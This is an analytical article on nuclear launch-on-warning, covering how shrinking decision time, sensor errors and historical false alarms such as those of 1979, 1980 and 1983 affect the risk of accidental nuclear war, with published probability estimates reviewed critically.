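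Missiles based closer to their targets arrive sooner. In 1983 Anatoly Alexandrov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, said that new American missiles in Europe would cut the time for avoiding a nuclear exchange from about 30 minutes to between five and seven. Marsh replied that submarines had already limited that time to five to nine minutes. She was right that the problem wasn't new, but a second short-range threat gives an attacker more ways to strike quickly.

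Basing missiles farther away can also give leaders more time. Soviet submarines moved from the Arctic to the American coasts in the late 1960s, but by 2006 Russia no longer kept any near those coasts. This made the 12-minute attack in Marsh's budget less likely for American leaders. The submarines could return, and so could forward-based missiles, because the treaty that removed American and Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe ended in 2019.

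Hypersonic glide vehicles can reduce decision time even if they arrive no sooner than a ballistic missile fired from the same place. A rocket carries the glider up and releases it, and the glider then flies towards its target at great speed inside the atmosphere. Infrared satellites can detect the rocket as usual, but the glider flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so it comes over the radar's horizon later. If leaders insist on confirmation from both kinds of sensor, the later radar detection leaves them less time to decide.

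Manoeuvring also adds ambiguity. NORAD predicts where a ballistic warhead will land by projecting its path, and a predicted impact on American territory is part of what makes a warning credible. A glider can turn, so its target is much harder to predict from its path halfway through the flight. Leaders might know that something is coming without knowing whether it is heading for a missile field, a naval base or the capital.

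Cruise missiles can cut warning more severely because they fly low and under power, without the bright plume of a large rocket. Marsh treated one launched close to the coast as the worst case in her study. The United States had some ability to detect such weapons through an airborne radar project, which it suspended in 2015. Chambers and colleagues considered a cruise missile or glider attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. Cruise missiles are poorly suited to surprising the ICBM force because, at the speed of an airliner, they would need about an hour or more to reach the inland silos from the sea. The danger is that one could kill the president, or make the president fear losing the chance to give an order.

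Attacks on satellites can remove the earliest warning without changing a missile's flight time. In Marsh's account, satellites report an ICBM launch after about two minutes, while the northern radars may need up to ten. Losing the satellites could shorten the notice by up to eight minutes. It would also put leaders under pressure to act on the radars alone, as Alan Phillips warned.

A blinded sensor can look like the start of an attack. Barrett and his co-authors, drawing on Blair's research, wrote that NORAD was prepared to count an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. According to Ryabikhin, Russian officials discussed writing into their military doctrine that an attack on the warning system would signal a coming nuclear strike, but left it out of the final version.

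Cyber interference mainly adds ambiguity. If an intruder plants false data or shuts down a display, operators may spend minutes working out which data to trust, though a real warhead would still land at the same time. Ryabikhin thought Russia could protect its nuclear command system by isolating it from the internet, but described the early-warning system as "quite open to cyber-attack". Chambers and colleagues also worried that earlier attacks might already have damaged American sensors by the time Russia attempted a disarming strike, which they thought most likely in the middle of a war.

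### How much time could better sensors add?

Better sensors can recover some of these minutes, especially against weapons that current sensors detect late. In 2019 Chambers and colleagues thought a working system for detecting and tracking gliders and cruise missiles was still many years away. They expected much less benefit against a large ballistic missile attack, where even perfect detection would add only "seconds or minutes" because the missiles' flight time limits the available warning.

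Marsh's time budget suggests that instant satellite detection would save about two minutes and instant confirmation another three to seven. A second infrared satellite could not provide that confirmation under the two-sensor rule.

Intelligence about an adversary's preparations could give leaders hours of warning. During the Cold War, American watch teams followed the daily routine of Soviet nuclear forces closely enough to notice changes. Chambers and colleagues found that this practice had faded, and recommended reviving it so that advisers could start discussing options before any missile was in the air. They acknowledged that analysts might read too much into what they saw. By Blair's account, NORAD's old crisis procedures gave such intelligence the same weight as satellite or radar data, and any two of the three were enough for high confidence. A single faulty sensor could therefore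 seem to confirm analysts' mistaken fear of attack.

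## How does a short window turn a sensor error into a possible launch?

Nearly every false alarm ends when someone finds the mistake. The few that remain are dangerous if they last until leaders must either launch or lose the chance, and the leaders believe them. Critics argue that a short window makes both more likely, because officers have less time to find the error and leaders have less evidence to weigh against their fears.

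### Alarms that outlast the window

Barrett and colleagues use a simple formula for the effect of time. They assume that the time officers need to resolve a false alarm, meaning to establish that it is false, varies at random around an average of y minutes. If leaders have w minutes, the share of false alarms still unresolved when time runs out is:

exp(−w/y)

Suppose, for illustration, that y is 2 minutes. Then 0.7 percent of false alarms remain unresolved after 10 minutes and 8 percent after 5 minutes, so halving the available time multiplies the unresolved share by about twelve.

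That share matters more if alarms are frequent. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD called between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year, about 143 on average, to evaluate possible threats to North America.

American forces stayed on heightened alert for 30 days during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. At the average rate, a crisis of that length would produce about 12 possible-threat alarms. If the alarms are independent, the chance that at least one stays unresolved is 1 − exp(−np), where n is the expected number of alarms and p is the unresolved share. This chance is about 8 percent with 10 minutes available and 62 percent with 5.

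The result depends just as heavily on y, the average resolution time. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) puts it between 1 and 6 minutes, most likely 3.5, so the illustration above is somewhat optimistic.

| Average time to resolve an alarm | Chance of an unresolved alarm in 30 days, with 10 minutes available | With 5 minutes available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.05% | 8% |
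| 2 minutes | 8% | 62% |
| 3.5 minutes | 49% | 94% |
| 6 minutes | 89% | 99% |

These figures vary too widely to serve as a forecast, but losing five minutes raises the risk in every row. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) also used NORAD's data and estimated about a 50 percent chance of a sufficiently severe false alarm during a lengthy crisis.

An unresolved alarm does not necessarily lead to a launch, because leaders can still decide to wait. Barrett and his co-authors treat an unresolved low-level alarm as enough to put a launch decision before the president during a crisis, but not in calm periods.

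### What the formula leaves out

Alarms are independent if one makes another no more or less likely. The alarms of 1980 were not independent, because a fault in a single NORAD communications computer put false missiles on the screens on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June. The last came while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. If alarms cluster like this, some crises will have none and others will have several in a few days, when officers are already on edge.

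A crisis could also produce more alarms, because countries move and exercise their forces more, which would probably make ambiguous launches more common. One such launch caused an alarm in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of its training. An American memo in the National Security Archive's collection records that the projected landing area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a threat assessment conference and ended it five minutes later, once they knew the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. A second type of sensor would not have exposed the mistake, because the missiles were real and only watching them for longer could show where they were going.

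One country's precautions can also set off the other's alarms. In 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces responding to a false alarm and respond in turn. An official would not rule it out, and hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

The NORAD counts are a weak guide to the present. Possible-threat conferences rose from 78 in 1979 to 255 in 1983, which suggests the rate is not constant. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that false alarms are more common early in a warning system's life, so the rate may have fallen since. But NORAD has released no figures since the mid-1980s. According to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony by Congress's audit agency, NORAD had dealt with the causes of the 1980 alarms by then, but false reports had not stopped. The older counts may also miss some equipment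 faults. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives NORAD's estimate that its computers or communications sent out false information two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no record of these incidents before June 1980.

Barrett and his co-authors also assumed the exponential form, and they acknowledge choosing it on mathematical grounds rather than from data. It implies that officers who have spent eight minutes on an alarm are just as likely to clear it in the next minute as if it had just appeared. In practice they would clear the easy alarms first, so those left after eight minutes would mostly be hard, and more would remain unresolved than the formula predicts.

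The radar check takes three to seven minutes in Marsh's timetable, so the risk of a mistaken launch could rise more abruptly once the window is too short to finish it. If the radars find nothing, most false alarms caused by satellite errors should end there. A 10-minute window would leave time to complete the check for nearly all alarms, but a 5-minute window would close before many of the checks were finished.

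Finally, the model assumes that leaders wait until the last possible minute. Frightened leaders might decide sooner.

### Four alarms by the clock

Four incidents dominate the public debate about false alarms. They support the argument about time less neatly than most retellings suggest.

| Alarm | What the system reported | Time to clear it | What made that possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | A mass attack, including more than 200 SLBMs | Anomalies noticed in about 1 minute; dismissed in 6 to 8 | Working sensors that showed no missiles |
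| United States, 3 June 1980 | 2 SLBMs, then 200, then other attacks on other screens | Doubted from the start; conference ended after 32 minutes | Silent sensors and screens that disagreed |
| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | One launch, then several | Podvig gives no figure | A satellite picture that did not confirm a launch, and too few missiles |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | One large rocket from Norway | Podvig gives no figure | Procedures that allowed leaders to wait |

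In November 1979 a test scenario got into NORAD's live warning display. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Officers noticed anomalies within a minute and judged the attack spurious in less than six, according to Defence Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, which is attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The two accounts probably use different start or end points.

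Either figure leaves time to spare if the attack consists of ICBMs that take half an hour to arrive, but submarine missiles leave much less. In Marsh's 12-minute attack, crews would have needed their launch order six to nine minutes after the attacking missiles took off, so an eight-minute check could have finished too late.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's reports to Carter, traces the June alarm minute by minute. The Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles, then 200, and six minutes later 2,020. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen also began to show an attack, and soon it listed 220 ICBMs as having already landed. The duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles. Even so, the conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time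 real ICBMs would have arrived.

In both American cases, the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so officers could compare the screens with sensors that were working normally. Hart and Goldwater list two more clues from June 1980: the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. These alarms were easy to expose, but when a satellite or radar itself makes the mistake, officers who check its output see the same error.

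A sensor error created this risk in the Soviet Union in 1983. The satellite warning system was new at the time, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) repeats the usual account, in which the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, defied protocol and refused to pass the warning to Moscow because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles.

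Podvig gave a less dramatic account in 2025. The warning seems to have reached the General Staff automatically. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellite's picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported that he thought the alarm was false. Investigators later blamed software that had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Podvig thinks senior officers would probably have recognised the error without Petrov, because alarms reached them fairly regularly and there is no evidence they were considering acting on this one.

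Podvig is also sceptical about the 1995 incident, when a Russian radar detected a scientific rocket. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar's operators had probably not received the notice. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with military leaders. Barrett and his co-authors count the incident as the only known case in which a leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a warning. But Podvig found no disinterested, knowledgeable source who confirmed that anyone had activated the briefcases. He did find some evidence that Yeltsin merely saw a demonstration of one the day after the launch.

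Podvig acknowledges that almost no documents about Soviet incidents are available and that most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, so the lack of evidence that commanders considered launching proves little. His argument from procedure is stronger. He thinks that leaders who received a warning would at most have sent a preliminary command that made a later launch order possible, and then waited for nuclear explosions. If he is right, the danger was smaller than the usual stories suggest because Soviet and Russian leaders did not have to decide before the missiles arrived. That supports the critics' view that decision time is what matters.

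A less famous incident came closer to the deadline. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the far east ran his computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The computer generated a warning of a missile attack from China, and the warning reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. If the Soviet Union had relied on launch on warning, and its missiles had needed three minutes to launch, the correction would have arrived about four minutes before the last chance to fire.

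### Why leaders believe the same alarm in a crisis

How far leaders should believe an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack seemed before it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much difference this makes:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

The left-hand side is the probability that an attack is under way, given the alarm. P(alarm) covers real and false alarms together.

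Suppose, using invented numbers, that a convincing false alarm appears on one peaceful day in a thousand and that a real attack would always trigger an alarm. In calm times, leaders might put the chance of an attack on any given day at one in a million. Over a million such days, they would expect one real alarm and about a thousand false ones. The chance that a particular alarm is real is therefore about 0.1 percent, so any sensible leader would wait.

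Now suppose that a severe crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in a hundred. Over 100,000 such days, there would be 1,000 real alarms and 99 false ones. An identical alarm would then have a 91 percent chance of being real.

A leader who believes the second alarm is reasoning correctly from the starting estimate, so training people to stay calm can't remove this part of the danger. But that estimate may be wrong. If leaders overestimated the other side's hostility and the true daily chance of attack was one in 10,000, the alarm had only a 9 percent chance of being real, not 91. Leaders should also allow for a crisis causing more false alarms. If it made them ten times as frequent, the 91 percent would fall to about 50.

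With only a few minutes, leaders have to rely on what they already believed about the enemy. More time would let them gather evidence that outweighs those beliefs if they are mistaken.

Podvig's list of Petrov's reasons closely fits the formula. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely despite the tension of 1983, so his estimate of P(attack) was low. He expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, which lowers P(alarm | attack) for the alarm he saw. He also knew that the new satellite system was unreliable, which raises P(alarm) because he could expect false alarms.

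His case also shows that poor relations are not enough to make an alarm credible. Officers dismissed the warnings both in the autumn of 1983, one of the tensest periods of the later Cold War, and in June 1980, within months of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The argument about belief applies best to a situation like the Cuban missile crisis, when leaders thought an attack might come within days.

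Some defenders conclude that a peacetime warning is unlikely to be credible enough to cause a launch. Podvig replied in 2006 that this is only partly true, because relations can worsen quickly and a severe accident could change the political context at once. Barrett and his co-authors give the example of a terrorist nuclear explosion, which could be mistaken for the start of an attack by the other superpower.

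### When one sensor is enough

NORAD's old crisis procedures were a rough version of this reasoning. They let a single sensor confirm analysts' expectation of an attack. A lost sensor could count as a positive report, so even a broken satellite link might have confirmed that expectation.

Leaders who act on one sensor give up a valuable check. In the invented crisis above, 99 of the 1,099 alarms were false. A second, independent sensor that wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in a hundred would reduce the 99 to about one. Leaders who acted on the first sensor alone would be about a hundred times as likely to be acting on a false alarm as leaders who waited for the second to confirm it.

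Lower standards also greatly increase the number of possible triggers. Threat assessment conferences averaged about one a year between 1977 and 1983. If unresolved low-level alarms also count, the total rises to about 143 a year, though officers would still clear most of them.

An incident on 3 October 1979 shows how convincing a single sensor can be. One of three radars on the American west coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Zbigniew Brzezinski that the duty officer should technically have started a higher-level conference call that included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. Hart and Goldwater identify the object as a rocket body in low orbit, about to fall back to Earth. Under the crisis procedures, that one report might have been enough.

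Russian procedures may loosen in a similar way. According to a study edited by Podvig and quoted by Barrett and his co-authors, the system can send a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, though operators might then apply stricter criteria and track the target for longer. This safeguard is sensible, but it takes minutes that Russian leaders may not have.

### Pressure and misplaced trust

Short deadlines also lead people to act before anyone has decided whether the alarm is real. Podvig pointed out in 2006 that the command system goes through essentially the same sequence for a false warning as for a real one. On 3 June 1980, less than two minutes after the first false display, the Strategic Air Command told its bomber crews to start their engines. It took this precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous. The Pacific Command's flying command post took off because a threat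 assessment conference had begun, and by Hart and Goldwater's account it did so after the NORAD commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

All these steps were reversible. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because trained people had caught the computer's error. That is good evidence that the human checks worked against a fairly obvious fault outside a major crisis. However, the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument appears in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), thought that more nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous if Soviet missile tests had coincided with the alarm or if the political situation had been worse.

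The same publication includes an account by Robert Gates, later defence secretary, of a call from Odom to Brzezinski at three in the morning. Odom reported that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and asked for confirmation before waking him. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. Convinced that the United States had to strike back, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

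Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story, and the date is uncertain. The 2012 publication places the calls in November 1979, but Kimball, who updated his article after more documents became public, places them on 3 June 1980. The later date fits better because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the fault filled the screens with twos.

If Kimball is right, duty officers doubted the alarm from the start while the president's closest security adviser was preparing to recommend a nuclear strike. The average resolution time in the formula should therefore include the time the officers' doubts take to reach the person who decides, because the White House can still be treating an alarm as real several minutes after officers have cleared it.

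Podvig argued in 2006 that a trusted warning system can be more dangerous than a distrusted one. Russian officers had watched their system decline for years, so he expected them to doubt its warnings. American officers thought highly of theirs and might not question a false warning that looked credible. The American system could therefore produce fewer serious false alarms but still be more likely overall to cause a launch.

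The expected number of mistaken launches depends on how many false alarms occur and how likely leaders are to act on each one. Suppose an old system produces ten serious false alarms a decade, and leaders have a one-in-1,000 chance of acting on each. An upgrade cuts the alarms to one a decade, but leaders trust the new system more, so the chance that they act on an alarm rises to one in 50. The expected number of mistaken launches doubles, from 0.01 to 0.02 a decade.

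Those numbers are invented, and the result could easily go the other way. If leaders' trust rose only as far as the improvement justified, they would act on an alarm only when it was likely to be real. Podvig's warning is strongest when leaders trust the system more than its performance justifies. He thought this would be a particular risk if Russia repaired its system all at once and officers had no time to learn its faults.

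Distrusting alarms is also risky, because a country that plans to launch on warning could lose its ICBMs if its officers ignore a real one. After the June 1980 alarms, Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead officers to do that. Podvig proposed taking warning systems out of the launch decision, so that officers could doubt an alarm without putting retaliation at risk.

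## How likely is a nuclear war started by a false alarm?

No false alarm has ever caused a nuclear war, so researchers cannot measure the probability directly. They estimate how often alarms occur, how often officers fail to clear them in time and how likely a leader would be to launch. Several published estimates are near 1 percent a year, which would add up to about 10 percent over a decade and 63 percent over a century. The uncertainty is huge, with the most detailed model giving a range from one in 5,000 to one in 14 each year.

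### One false alarm or two

In 1985, Marsh estimated how long the United States could expect to go before an accidental nuclear war. Her answer depended almost entirely on whether the president would act on a warning from one kind of sensor or require warnings from two.

She estimated that if the president were willing to launch on a single low-confidence report, the expected wait for a nuclear war started by a false alarm would be at least one year. Threat assessment conferences happened once a year on average, but the wait could be longer because an alarm would also have to last long enough to convince the president.

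If the president would launch only when both kinds of sensor indicated an attack, a mistaken launch would require two false alarms to overlap for at least three minutes, the shortest time in which crews could launch. For an ICBM attack lasting 30 minutes, the second alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. If false alarms occurred at random about once a year, the chance of that would be 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.005 percent. Marsh concluded that the expected wait for such an overlap was at least 19,467 years.

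This figure depends on the assumption that the two alarms are independent. If one false alarm in a thousand came from a fault that corrupted the data from both kinds of sensor, the expected wait would fall to about 950 years. Marsh also assumed peacetime conditions, so her result is of little use for estimating the risk in a crisis, when one sensor might be enough.

In 1986, Wallace and colleagues thought both superpowers would feel forced to adopt launch on warning during a crisis. They estimated a chance of about 50 percent that a long crisis would produce a sufficiently severe false alarm. The annual risk of war also depends on how often such crises happen and how likely leaders are to launch after such an alarm. If a long crisis came once in 50 years and leaders launched in response to half of such alarms, the risk would be 0.5 percent a year.

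### A simulation of American and Russian alarms

Barrett and colleagues built a model in 2013 that included these missing steps. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works back through the events that would have to combine to cause it. Engineers use the same method to study nuclear power plants. Each route to war in the tree has roughly this form:

mistaken launches per year = false alarms per year × P(alarm reaches the leader) × P(leader launches)

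The model adds up the rates of mistaken launch by each route, some in calm periods and others in crises. In a crisis, a low-level alarm that officers cannot clear in time may also reach the leader. The model assumes that alarms follow a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive independently at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one mistaken launch in a year is then 1 − exp(−r), where r is the total yearly rate of mistaken launches. When r is small, this chance is almost equal to r.

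Few of the inputs are known, so the researchers gave most of them a range:

- The annual chance of a US-Russian crisis runs from 0 to 6 percent, with 2 percent most likely. The 2 percent comes from counting the Cuban missile crisis as the only such crisis in 50 years. A crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days.
- Alarm rates come from NORAD's records for 1977 to 1983, with each year equally likely to be typical. The model assumes that Russia's system behaves like the American one.
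- The chance that an apparent attack involves ICBMs rather than submarine missiles can be anything from 0 to 100 percent.
- The chance that a leader would launch on a false alarm averages one in three in calm periods and one in two in a crisis.

A computer then drew 10,000 combinations of values and calculated the risk for each. The researchers ran the model once assuming that leaders might launch at any time, and once assuming that they would believe an alarm only in a crisis.

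| Annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 percent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if one country keeps its submarines farther away | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Median if both do | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if one country is off alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
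| Median if both are | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The means are higher than the medians because some combinations of inputs produce very high risks. Ordinary false alarms contributed much more to the risk than nuclear terrorism did. At the median, a leader would be warned of a false attack about once a century because of an ordinary alarm, and about once in 1,700 years because of a terrorist explosion mistaken for an attack.

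### What the model says about two remedies

Keeping submarines far from the other country's coast gives officers more time to clear alarms, and in the model the median risk falls by two-thirds when both countries do it. The average risk probably falls by less, by about half at most, because the extra time helps only with unresolved alarms in a crisis, and about half the average risk comes from calm periods.

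The researchers assumed that a country could not respond to a false alarm while its missiles were off alert, so the risk falls roughly in proportion to the time spent off alert. Podvig, who proposed the idea, wanted missiles off alert most of the time rather than half the time. If both countries kept them off alert throughout calm periods, the median would fall from 0.9 percent to about 0.3 percent, the figure in the crisis-only column.

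These results cover only wars that start by mistake. The model leaves out the possibility that either measure might encourage a deliberate attack, so it cannot show whether either one would make nuclear war less likely overall.

### Estimates from past mishaps and crises

In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) used historical incidents instead of sensor data. He started with a list of 20 mishaps compiled by Alan Phillips, added Soviet incidents, and assumed that many more Soviet incidents remained secret. He weighted each mishap by how easily someone could mistake it for an attack. A false missile warning that left leaders 15 minutes or less counted five times as much as an ordinary mishap in a crisis and ten times as much as one in calm conditions.

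The weights added up to 100 units of risk. Lundgren started with a guess that each unit had a 10 percent chance of producing a mistake. He counted only one real mistake, the Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983, which lowered the estimate to 1.4 percent per unit. Since a mistake might not lead to war, he adjusted for that and estimated a 34.9 percent risk of nuclear war from mishaps over the 44 years of the Cold War, or about 1 percent a year. His 95 percent range for the whole period runs from 3.5 to 78.3 percent.

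This result depends heavily on the 1983 alarm, without which the estimate falls to 14.6 percent, or less than 0.4 percent a year. Lundgren treated the alarm as a failure of the Soviet command system that Stanislav Petrov happened to correct. If senior officers would probably have recognised the error anyway, as Podvig thinks, the lower estimate is more accurate.

Lundgren also calculated that the expected risk from mishaps would be 70.7 percent in a Cold War fought entirely under launch on warning and 18 percent in one fought entirely without it. This comparison is weak evidence against the posture, because he had already assumed that it made missile warnings five times as easy to mistake for an attack and more likely to lead to war. With those assumptions, his model gives a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis under launch on warning a 32 percent risk of war by mishap, compared with 7 percent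 for the original.

He cites Wallace and colleagues in support, but describes their 50 percent figure as the chance of inadvertent war in a 30-day crisis, when it is actually the chance of a false alarm.

The more recent *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020) puts the risk of a full-scale nuclear war from all causes at about 1 percent a year, give or take a factor of three. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, reached this figure by ruling out risks ten times higher and ten times lower. At 10 percent a year, the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years of mutual deterrence. He thought 0.1 percent was too optimistic because it implies that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war.

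The argument against 10 percent is strong, but the one against 0.1 percent is mostly intuition. Hellman informally polled about 1,000 people, and the vast majority shared his view of both numbers, but this is only evidence of opinion. He also tried a more structured method in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, where he considered only a crisis over Cuba and divided the path to full-scale war into four steps, from a triggering event to escalation after the first nuclear weapon is used. Because this estimate leaves out every other cause, it is a lower bound on the total risk.

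Hellman's 1 percent covers all causes of nuclear war, so the share from false alarms must be less than 1 percent. That is hard to reconcile with a mean of 2 percent for false alarms alone, though the ranges overlap.

### Would a leader launch?

The agreement around 1 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, because every estimate depends on guesses about events that have never happened. The most important guess in the 2013 simulation is the chance that a leader would launch.

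The researchers started by treating every value of this chance, p, from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If leaders have faced n false alarms and launched on none of them, the updated distribution and its mean are:

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, with mean 1/(n + 2)

The mean chance of launch is 1/2 with no cases, 1/3 after one case and 1/12 after ten. The supplement by Barrett and colleagues sets the number of cases, n, to 0 for crises because no leader is known to have considered a launch over a false alarm during one. The model's 50 percent chance of launch in a crisis therefore reflects only the lack of data. If the true chance were 1 percent, the crisis-only mean would fall from 1 percent a year to about 0.02 percent a year.

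For calm periods they used n = 1, counting the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995 as a case in which a leader decided not to launch. Podvig doubts that Boris Yeltsin ever faced such a decision. Removing the incident would raise the mean from 1/3 to 1/2, so the estimated danger in calm periods would increase because a scare was less serious than previously thought. The formula is reasonable for a long record, but with zero or one case the result depends almost entirely on the starting assumption.

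Under the same formula, the calm-period estimate barely depends on how common false alarms have been. Suppose the two countries together have had 1.7 serious alarms a year for 37 years, or about 63, and officers passed none of them up to a leader. The chance that they would pass up the next one is then 1/65. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and by the 1/3 chance of a launch gives about 0.9 percent a year. If alarms had always been half as common, there would have been about 31 of them, the chance of passing up the next one would be 1/33, and the result would still be about 0.9 percent a year.

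Barrett and his co-authors noticed this effect when they varied the alarm rate. Because of it, their calm-period estimate depends mainly on the length of the quiet record and the starting assumptions, and only slightly on the sensors. Improving the sensors now should still reduce the risk, because the earlier harmless alarms would remain in the record.

### Old data and missing causes

The alarm counts are also more than 40 years old, and they may partly reflect how NORAD worked rather than how often its sensors failed. Marsh attributed the rise in missile display conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. NORAD also changed how it called threat assessment conferences. It held two in 1980 and none from 1981 to 1983, but the simulation still treats 1980 as just as typical as any of the later years.

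Barrett and his co-authors thought their estimate of the crisis rate was probably too high, because it relied heavily on Cold War history. They also warned that the model could understate the total risk because it left out many ways the system could fail. They advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (2016), a RAND paper, explored some of the missing causes but gave no probability. For example, both kinds of sensor might confirm the launch of an American ICBM converted to carry a conventional warhead, even though no nuclear attack was under way.

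One of his scenarios shows how several events, each with an innocent explanation, could together look like the start of an attack. A Russian radar has begun failing reliability tests, and budget problems have left only one satellite able to see the northern American missile fields. The satellite detects flares that might come from an oil facility or from rockets. Then a piece of space debris hits the satellite and its signal stops. Officers in Moscow have to decide whether they have seen a launch followed by sabotage.

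Barrett also noted that only one side may think there is a crisis. In 1983, by his account, Soviet leaders temporarily misread a NATO exercise called Able Archer as cover for a nuclear strike. The 2 percent figure covers only crises that both sides recognised, so it would miss such periods.

The models also cover only the United States and Russia. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 2016 that a Chinese warning system and Chinese missiles on alert would add to the risk of a mistaken launch.

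### What the quiet years can tell us

The fact that no nuclear war has happened rules out only the highest estimates. Barrett and his co-authors tested their model against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, when they believed the current warning and launch procedures were in place. The table extends the same calculation to 2026.

| Assumed annual risk | Chance of 37 years without an inadvertent war | Chance of 51 years |
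|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 95% |
| 1% | 69% | 60% |
| 2% | 47% | 36% |
| 8% | 5% | 1% |

If the risk of a nuclear war started by a false alarm were 2 percent a year, there would be a nearly even chance of going 37 years without one. Someone who initially thought 0.1 percent and 2 percent equally plausible should therefore favour the lower figure after 37 such years, but only by about two to one. With the extra 14 years, the odds are still less than three to one. The researchers could reject a mean annual risk above 8 percent with 95 percent confidence, and they conceded that many readers would find even 8 percent implausibly high.

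The absence of nuclear war so far may be even weaker evidence that the risk is low. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, a forum post, raises the possibility of observation selection: people can look back on the record only if they survived it. This matters most for a war that would leave nobody to study it. Many people would survive a smaller nuclear war, so the absence of one is still some evidence about the risk.

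### Safety or luck?

Near misses could provide more information than quiet years. In a book chapter, Hellman compared each year to a coin toss that has so far always landed on tails, meaning no nuclear war. If every toss had fallen flat at once, the coin would seem heavily weighted towards tails, but if some had first teetered on their edge, as in a near miss, the run of tails would look more like luck.

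It is hard to tell which false alarms came close to starting a nuclear war. Scott Sagan called this "the catch 22 of close calls", as quoted by the Hudson Institute. People can take a false alarm that ends without a launch as evidence that the safeguards work or that they will eventually fail, so more alarms give both sides of the debate more evidence for what they already believe.

People who think the risk is low can point to how the American alarms ended. In June 1980, according to PBS, officers reviewed the raw sensor data and found that no missiles had been launched. A commentary on the defence site Warrior Maven calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated, noting that a Senate report from that year found that NORAD had never held a missile attack conference, the stage that brings in the president. This is good evidence that the early checks could stop an obvious fault, but weaker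 evidence about rare failures. Six threat assessment conferences all stopped short of the president, and that record is statistically compatible with a chance as high as 39 percent that the next would go further.

The alarms also varied more than the reassuring account suggests. Marsh wrote that in all six cases the sensor site had seen no sign of a launch. But according to the National Security Archive, the west coast radar's mistaken report of October 1979 also led to a threat assessment conference. Officers could not dismiss that alarm by checking whether the radar had reported a launch, because the false report came from the radar itself.

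Sagan thought that luck and individual good sense, as well as good procedures, had helped prevent disaster. His argument draws on normal accident theory, which *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) applies to nuclear alert and launch systems. According to the theory, some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that one step quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to stop. Launch on warning is especially tightly coupled because the missiles' flight time sets the deadline. Engineers can fix the faults behind past alarms, but the theory predicts that the dangerous alarm will come from a combination of faults they haven't seen.

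The theory does not predict how often such a combination will occur, and even people who lived through the same event disagree about how close it came to war. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) mapped 14 routes to nuclear war and collected 60 historical incidents. They declined to calculate a probability because experts disagree about how close those incidents came to war, and any figure would have required "considerable guesswork".

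## Which states would launch on warning today?

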